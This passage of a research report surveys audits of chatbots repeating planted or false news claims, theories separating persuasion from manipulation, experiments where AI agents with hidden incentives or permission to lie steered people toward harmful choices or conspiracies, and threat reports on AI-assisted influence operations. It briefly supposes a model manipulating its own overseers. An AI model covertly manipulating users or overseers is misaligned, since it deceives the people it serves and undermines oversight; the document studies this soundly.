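Later audits found larger effects by choosing harder topics. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Like NewsGuard's figure, this includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers, and Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers.

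One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Researchers asked Mistral eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. The Russian defence ministry had announced the capture, and whatever it intended by doing so was the same in all eight attempts.

The think tank Demos found a rate between these extremes. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them.

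The results conflict less than they appear to, because Alyukov and colleagues mixed obscure claims with widely debunked ones, while GDI looked for the topics on which chatbots were most likely to fail. Neither study shows how often ordinary users ask such questions. If one news question in a thousand concerned a data void, and a chatbot stated the planted claim as true in a third of those cases, about one answer in 3,000 would contain it. The risk would be much higher for someone with relatives near Volnoye.

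The last step has the least evidence. If a user reads Mistral's answer and tells a cousin that Volnoye has fallen, the user is sharing misinformation in good faith, two steps after a ministry's announcement. This is plausible, but these audits measured only what chatbots answered, so they can't be used to estimate how many planted claims users go on to repeat.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

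A chatbot can also get the news wrong when no one has planted false information. Such errors matter more as more people use chatbots for news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents did so.

The broadest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue, such as poor sourcing, in 45% of the answers. The headline of a news article on the audit, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, described all of these issues as errors, although the article put major accuracy errors at 20%.

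Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes Forum AI's test of chatbots on questions about politics, healthcare and foreign affairs. NewsGuard's regular audits are narrower and test whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. They include *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard ran the same kind of test with falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them.

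| Source | Date | What the testers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots, false claims in the news | 35% of answers repeated the claim, up from 18% a year earlier |
| EBU | Published October 2025 | 4 chatbots, questions about news and current affairs | 20% of answers had major accuracy errors |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% of answers repeated the claim |
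| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 chatbots, more than 3,100 questions | Nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions on 15 state-backed falsehoods | About three quarters of answers debunked the claim |

The rates don't form a trend because NewsGuard takes its claims from current news. The claims change between audits, and one batch may be harder than another. NewsGuard's January figure also doesn't mean that 28% of all chatbot answers about the news are false, because every question was about a false claim. Google made a similar objection to NPR's questions, calling them rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

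The testers also had to decide what counts as a failure. NPR asked whether each answer challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer that did only some of this as "muddled", a kind of failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could not find official confirmation. Google argued that many "failed" answers gave users helpful context and links, but someone who stopped reading Meta AI's answer after two paragraphs would have learned only the false story.

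Checking only factual accuracy also misses some misleading content. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

NPR's experiment is the most useful of these because it compared chatbots with search engines, which people would probably use instead. NPR checked how often the first page of search results offered only the false version. Chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, although Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. Moving users from search links to chatbots might reduce the number who come away misinformed, even if the chatbots still fail a quarter of the time. The comparison covers only 15 falsehoods,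 all in English, so it is a weak basis for ranking the products.

### Sorting by harm instead

The fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster sorted falsehoods by how they might affect people rather than by intent. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, they examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. The items included videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots, and together had tens of millions of views.

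The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items gave people a substantively false picture and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also used a harm model from an earlier four-year project to assess whether each item could cause or contribute to specific consequences. They found substantive potential for this in 46 items and little or none in the other 66. At least 48 items were therefore seriously misleading but unlikely to lead to any of the harms in the model.

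Those harms fall into eight fields, including social unrest, abuse, financial loss through scams, damage to health, and belief in dangerous conspiracy theories. A chatbot's mistake about a medicine and a fraudster's video promoting a fake medicine would both belong under health. Full Fact also estimated that most of the possible outcomes (39) could affect a large part or all of society, while ten could affect a particular group, eight could affect individuals with no group in common, and one could affect a specific person.

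These numbers describe only the 112 items, not AI-generated falsehoods in general, because the researchers did not try to collect a representative sample. "Potential" is also a judgement about what could happen. Counting actual injuries or losses would require tracing what people did after they saw an item, which is much harder.

There is a good case for sorting false claims by harm rather than intent. A patient who takes the wrong dose needs the same treatment whether the advice came from a chatbot's mistake or a swindler's lie, and a health service that tracked only deliberate falsehoods would miss the harm done by honest mistakes. Sorting by harm also helps fact-checkers with limited time to deal first with honest errors that could hurt people and leave harmless fakes alone. It also works when intent is unknown or when, as with most chatbot errors, nobody meant to deceive.

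Some incident databases already take this approach. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, treats chatbots that spread false information as a harm to communities. The entry does not depend on anyone having meant to deceive. (The OECD notes that the monitor does not represent its official views.)

The main objection, which follows from the European Commission's point about remedies, is that two falsehoods with the same consequence may need different ones. A chatbot's unintended error calls for work on accuracy. Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Publishing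 a good fact-check, or getting the chatbot to disclose that it found only one side's claims, could therefore help. These measures would not deter the fraudster with the fake medicine, who has to be stopped with account bans, blocked payments and prosecution. Prosecution, in turn, makes no sense for a chatbot that misreads a web page.

GDI's test of a blocklist shows that a chatbot may still repeat false claims after deceptive sources are blocked. The test stopped Claude from searching 191 websites, most of which were presumably sources of the claims being tested. Sites on the list appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not fall detectably. The counts were 10 and 13 out of 34, too few to show a difference. A plausible explanation is that other sites had already copied the claims. Blocking a propaganda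 site may still be worthwhile, but the chatbot also has to recognise when its remaining sources are poor.

Accuracy work and enforcement overlap somewhat. In a press release about its audit, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. A regulator could require a developer to test and correct its chatbot without accusing anyone of lying. That would enforce a duty of care, and it would require evidence of error rates and neglected warnings rather than the proof of intent needed in a case against a fraudster.

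Harm is therefore a better guide than intent to which falsehoods deserve attention, but intent is more useful for deciding what to do about them. A developer needs to consider both. If it only measured its chatbot's error rate, it could reduce that rate to zero and still offer a model that writes convincing investment scams on request. If it only refused such requests and banned the people who made them, the chatbot would still wrongly tell patients that their hospital's emergency department had closed.

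## Where persuasion becomes manipulation, and how strong it is in AI systems

It is harder to establish that a chatbot manipulated someone than to check a factual claim, such as whether a hospital has closed its emergency department, because manipulation depends on how the influence worked as well as on what the chatbot said. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes influence manipulative, and Bengio and colleagues note that the line between persuasion and manipulation is contested. Most experimenters measure how far people's opinions moved, which doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, because an honest argument can move someone as far as a trick can.

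### Four accounts of the line

On one view, manipulation gets around a person's reason instead of engaging it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of doing this, both taken from the bioethics literature. Influence can bypass reason by working below awareness. It can also counter reason by stirring up a fear or desire that the person notices but gives in to, as when a shopping assistant talks about burglaries until an anxious customer buys a third alarm. A well-made lie is hard to fit into this view, because an investor who studies forged financial statements, checks the arithmetic and then buys shares has reasoned carefully throughout.

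On another account, influence is manipulative only if the manipulator hides it, or at least hides how it works. That fits the companion app whose guilt-inducing messages keep a lonely user online without the user quite noticing why. But if the user read about the technique, recognised it in the next message, and still stayed out of guilt, it would be odd to say that the app had stopped manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the philosopher Klenk, who argues from counterexamples that manipulation needn't be covert. They still treat covertness as important, but they leave it out of their definition.

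That definition is mostly about exploiting weakness. An AI output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The clause about misrepresentation covers the forged accounts. The definition also doesn't depend on what a model intends, because the output only has to be likely to have these effects.

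Exploiting weakness is sometimes hard to identify because there is no neutral alternative. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die, and the patient will probably react differently to each. A surgeon who gives both numbers still has to put one first. Under the definition, someone has to judge whether the wording made the patient's decision worse, and two reasonable doctors might disagree.

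On the remaining account, influence is manipulative when it works against the target's interests, as when a salesman pushes a useless warranty for the commission. This wrongly excludes the case of a chatbot that invents an alarming scan result to make a smoker quit, which is manipulation even though the smoker benefits. It also wrongly includes an honest appeal that persuades someone to donate a kidney to a stranger, because the donor gives up a good deal.

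Real conversations usually mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Someone labelling a transcript of such a conversation would have to judge each remark separately.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the damage that influence itself does to a person's autonomy or ability to think clearly. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from the new belief or action. They hold that rational persuasion does no process harm but can lead to a harmful outcome. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

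Manipulation, by contrast, does process harm whatever the outcome. Philosophers call it a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Someone could therefore accept that the chatbot manipulated the smoker and still think the lie was justified. That seems to describe the case better than denying that it was manipulation.

The distinction between process and outcome matters to developers because process is easier to test. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, so developers can't label it good or bad in advance. But they can find a threat, an invented credential or an unsupported guarantee in a transcript before anyone acts on it. Testing process alone would still miss sound dietary advice that ends in an eating disorder, so developers also need to examine outcomes.

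In a footnote, El-Sayed and colleagues say that sound arguments don't count as rational persuasion if the listener can't understand them, for instance because they are full of technical terms. They regard this as closer to manipulation in disguise. The point matters a lot for the experiments, because it is similarly doubtful whether a chatbot persuades rationally when it produces true claims faster than anyone can check them.

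### Manipulating with true statements

Suppose a financial chatbot that earns a hidden commission on a fund mentions the fund's three best years, low fees and well-known manager, but leaves out the seven years in which the fund lost money. Every sentence is true, but the customer comes away with a badly distorted picture. El-Sayed and colleagues list this kind of cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion.

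Misinformation and manipulation overlap, but neither category contains the other. If a chatbot misreads a timetable and a traveller misses the last train, the traveller has been misinformed, but nobody was trying to manipulate them. A parent who sincerely believes a false story about a vaccine and shames other parents into refusing it is spreading misinformation through manipulation.

Requiring a model to say only true things would therefore stop only some manipulation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such a rule. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models substantially shifted belief in whichever direction they argued, and debunking was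 not consistently more effective than promoting. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the ones that debunked them.

When Costello and colleagues told them to use only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the damage. In the condition that allowed models to lie to promote a conspiracy, any lies they told counted as manipulation, because misrepresentation is part of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The debunking condition is closer to ordinary persuasion.

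The accuracy rule probably worked so well because few true facts support a false conspiracy theory. It would help less with the fund, because the chatbot had many true, favourable facts to choose from.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments measured persuasion on political questions. In a 2025 study led by Kobi Hackenburg, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, summarises the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He reports that a conversation moved people's views by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was 41% to 52% more than a single written message did, depending on the model.

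Telling a model to pack its answers with facts worked well, and so did extra training for persuasion. Tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics added little, which is somewhat reassuring about personalised propaganda. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Conversations with AI also persuade people more than political advertising does. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a chatbot talked with likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with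 campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. These experiments, too, measured persuasion rather than manipulation.

The evidence so far doesn't show how AI compares with people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again. To motivate the experts, Hackenburg and colleagues offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters choose the ten positions.

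| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the positions 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
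| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The points are on a 100-point scale and measure the difference from people who chatted about something non-political. The coaching tool let the debaters question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any moment in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

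Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters by holding it to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. With only 13 groups, the exact percentages deserve little weight. Participants also seemed unable to spot the errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

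These experiments were designed to measure persuasion, with models that were instructed to provide information and argued openly for a position. But people can only inspect and reject a reason if they have time to look at it, and someone in a 14-minute chat is unlikely to check 37 claims. The footnote about unintelligible arguments suggests that some of this influence is manipulation even when every claim is true. However, the effect did not fade faster than the effect of human persuaders. This is some evidence against manipulation, because one might expect faster fading if people had simply given in to the number of claims.

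The effect faded a great deal, though. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion changed behaviour, using a cause that most people would regard as good. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. On average, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor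 the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Experiments with hidden aims

To study manipulation, experimenters have to give the model something to hide. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product the person didn't need or habitually blaming themselves. One agent only tried to help. Another had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of incentive plus a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

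| Agent | Switched to a harmful option (money) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Switched to the best option (money) | Switched to the best option (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money: 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden incentive.)

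This experiment measured manipulation by almost any definition, since the agents hid their aims and worked against the participants' interests. Few participants noticed, and between 76% and 87% called the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had only a hidden incentive, and 29% did so when it also had the tactics.

The tactics barely changed the decisions. A company could build such an agent by instructing it to favour one product, without a psychologist's help. However, the participants had nothing at stake, so they had little reason to read a loan's terms, as someone choosing a real loan might. The groups were also small, at around 39 people each, because the 233 participants were split across three agents and two domains.

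Google DeepMind's experiments are much larger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health, and exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. They then gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, by making a commitment in principle in one task and by committing money in another.

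The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both main conditions. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they instead told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side, with no model involved.

Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately. They measured *propensity* by counting how often the model used manipulative techniques, and *efficacy* by how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The model manipulated when told to, and in the experimental setting it could change both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between countries and topics, so we could infer little about financial advice in India from a reassuring result on public policy in the UK.

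The most useful finding is that how often a model manipulates (propensity) did not consistently predict how often it succeeds (efficacy). El-Sayed and colleagues argued for concentrating on process partly because they expected manipulative processes to lead to harmful outcomes, and this result weakens that part of their case. A developer that counts manipulative phrases in transcripts, perhaps to set a threshold, is measuring process harm and can't assume that outcome harm will follow the same pattern.

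The propensity score measures manipulation. The efficacy score is less specific, because a good argument in the same conversation may have changed the participant's mind. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the score "persuasive" efficacy.

All of these experiments took place in short sessions that people had signed up for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead reports an experiment in which 3,160 participants were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group got a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group got an ordinary chatbot, and a third got an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

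Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were about the same size, the covert effect would be hard to tell from zero.

The open conversation was persuasion. The covert condition counts as manipulation if hiding the aim is enough, but it may not count on the other accounts, since an argument about economic policy can be sound no matter who arranged for it to appear.

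The two conditions differed in more than openness, so we can't conclude that honesty makes persuasion stronger. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot had to wait for someone to bring it up, and most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a more direct test of openness. The researchers chose 60 UK policy positions on which AI had proved especially persuasive and showed some participants a notice before the chat. A notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 positions, by at least 2 points each. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI did little. The experiment measured persuasion, but its results support the view that hiding an aim gives the persuader an advantage. A law that requires chatbots to disclose that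 they are AI, but not what their purpose is, may therefore protect people very little.

Covert experiments on people who haven't agreed to take part are much harder to justify ethically than experiments on volunteers. In one described in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit forum without revealing that the accounts were AI. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the accounts had finished posting, and complaints followed. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the accounts' persuasive tactics. The experiment was manipulative at least in that the accounts hid that they were AI. Future evidence on covert persuasion will probably come from volunteers, who may be more alert or more trusting than ordinary users.

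### When the target is another model

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators use models as the targets. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, tested whether ten recent models could each change the opinion of another language model through dialogue. Success rates ranged from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

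Those rates are less alarming than they look next to the human results, because they count any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small. Even a target that went from firmly opposed to very slightly less opposed counted.

In a related test the persuader tried to manipulate a vote, and success rates ran from 65.3% to 94.4%. Doubao had the highest rate, although it had the lowest in the opinion test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 77.4%. Other models ranked about the same in both tests, with Gemini 3 Pro high and GPT-5.2 low. A developer that ran only one test could still badly misjudge a particular model.

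These tests measure how easily the target is persuaded as well as how persuasive the other model is. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to the targets, because training rewards language models for going along with what users want. They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to resist persuasion and tested it against the same eight persuaders as before. Its average change of opinion fell by 62%. Since the persuaders had not changed, a large part of the original score must have come from the target's readiness to agree.

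Liu and colleagues define persuasion and manipulation together as causing significant shifts of opinion, especially by unfair or non-transparent means. The tests record the shift but not the means, so they measure persuasion rather than manipulation, and they measure it on models rather than people. They can show whether one AI agent could talk another into a bad decision, which matters if agents negotiate or vote on someone's behalf, and they can compare many models quickly under identical conditions. They can't show how a tired or suspicious person would react, or whether that person would finish reading the message.

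### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Simon accepts that AI persuasion is real but doubts that it will make as much difference as some people fear. He thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Experimenters get participants' attention by paying them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) likewise points out that most research on AI persuasion looks at people who had no choice about seeing the message.

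Outside the laboratory, few people seem willing to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an essay on a feature in the journal *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" and cites a 2026 US midterm campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot.

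If 1.7% of the people a campaign contacts have a full conversation, and each moves by the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average movement among everyone contacted is about 0.2 points. If the effect decays to 1.9 points, the average is about 0.03. Even these rough estimates are optimistic, because most of the voters who replied didn't stay long.

The 1.7% figure is limited as evidence about persuasion because campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Tadepalli also argues from the election results, noting that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. That is weak evidence, since many things can move an election and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation.

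AI may nevertheless persuade voters more cheaply than other methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both the cost of getting people to receive a message and the chance that they accept it. Simon gives its estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those rates, a campaign using AI would persuade at most about twice as many voters for the same money.

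One reply to Simon is that chatbots already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that controlled such a chatbot could reach its users without texting them. Velez and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation, and their result supports Simon, at least for one economic policy over eight weeks.

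The size of the audience complicates that conclusion. If a chatbot had 50 million voters among its users, a shift of 1 percentage point would mean half a million people changing their answer on a policy. The Huxiu essay similarly argues that small effects could add up to considerable power if a platform becomes the single entrance to search, shopping and political information. The half-million estimate holds only if the shift is real and lasting, and no rival chatbot pushes users the other way.

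Simon's argument fits politics more closely than other kinds of influence. People already hold political views and rarely ask a machine to change them. When they ask which loan to take or what to do about a headache, they are already listening and may have no firm opinion. The participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were in roughly this position, and the agents with hidden aims influenced them strongly. A model trying to influence the people who oversee it would have a similar advantage, since reading its output is their job.

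For the same reason, the small effect that Velez and colleagues found shouldn't reassure anyone about commercial manipulation. They studied a political opinion, and Sabour and colleagues studied hypothetical choices. An experiment could settle the question by giving people an assistant that secretly earned commission, recording what they bought with their own money over several weeks, and reimbursing them afterward.

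## Disinformation and influence campaigns run with AI

Unlike an experimenter, someone running an influence operation can't pay people to read to the end. The operator has to pick an audience, make content for it, get that content seen, and hide who is behind it. AI has made some of these tasks much easier and left the others about as hard as before.

### What developers can see

Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe accounts they have banned and what the users were doing. An AI developer may see a campaign while the operator is still planning it, whereas a social media company usually notices it once its posts are circulating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* mentions operators who used AI to debug code and write performance reviews boasting of their campaigns.

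Developers can see little of a campaign after it goes live, and they can't see campaigns that run on another developer's model. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, which the company selected as notable rather than typical.

The two main publishers of these reports also define the subject differently. OpenAI's definition requires operators to hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic's requires an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, and treats concealment as typical but not essential. Anthropic's definition can therefore cover Russian state media staff who used Claude to prepare captions and scripts for broadcast. A broadcast that the Russian channel RT airs under its own name fits OpenAI's definition less well.

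Both companies rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it.

### Three operations

The LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. According to Anthropic, the agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under invented reporters' names, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them.

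The timing of the articles showed that the network's supposedly unrelated sites were coordinated. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that the clients had a stake in that conflict, but it could not identify them and found no sign that a government directed the operation. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

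The second case is a fake think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users, very likely in Russia, who promoted an "International Burke Institute" supposedly based in Israel. The institute published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote social media posts and replies advertising the institute's website, but OpenAI's models did not write the site itself. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including a piece on migration credited to a professor of food science.

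OpenAI found the institute by investigating AI-generated social media posts. Typical posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

The third operation had the widest reach, through a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for the station, Radio Lengo Songo. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation scored its staff on their articles and asked Claude who to keep and who to fire. Anthropic linked the operator to an influence branch of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, after a tip from the investigative project All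 Eyes on Wagner.

Anthropic put the operation in Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. But Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, years before Claude was available, so AI helped fill the airtime of a station that already had listeners.

### What AI changes at each stage

**Choosing a target and a message.** AI can use large amounts of data to sort people into groups that an operator can address separately. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system that profiled Malaysian voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, drawing on census data and millions of voter records. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies this, and Axios could not verify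 the documents. Detailed profiles may help persuasion less than their buyers hope, since tailoring added little in the persuasion experiments. They are more useful for deciding whom to approach or threaten.

The savings from AI are clearest in producing content. One man in rural Bangladesh used AI to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented news stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. AI also removes the language errors that used to expose foreign operators. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any trace of Russian, but they relied on cruder translation elsewhere. An article on the institute's site called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

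Developers' safeguards somewhat limit what campaigns can produce, and a refusal can keep out the worst content without ending a campaign. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Central African operation, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

**Building false accounts and outlets.** AI can generate profile photos, biographies and enough articles to make a new site look busy, but it can't supply a reputation, so some operators publish in outlets that already have one. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two cases, one of which is an Iranian network of fake journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) counts seven invented authors and almost 100 articles, which the network placed in real publications, including a small Florida newspaper. An article there benefits from whatever trust readers already have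 in the newspaper, an advantage that none of LKM's 70 sites had.

**Distributing it.** More output doesn't reliably bring more reach, as Anthropic's ratings suggest:

| Operation | Output or network | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| LKM's news sites | 8,913 articles | Two |
| Platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
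| Pro-Awami League videos in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented stories | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts | Three |
| Central African radio | Daily broadcasts on an existing station | Four |

These categories are rough. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI's description of the same category includes some breakout to real audiences.

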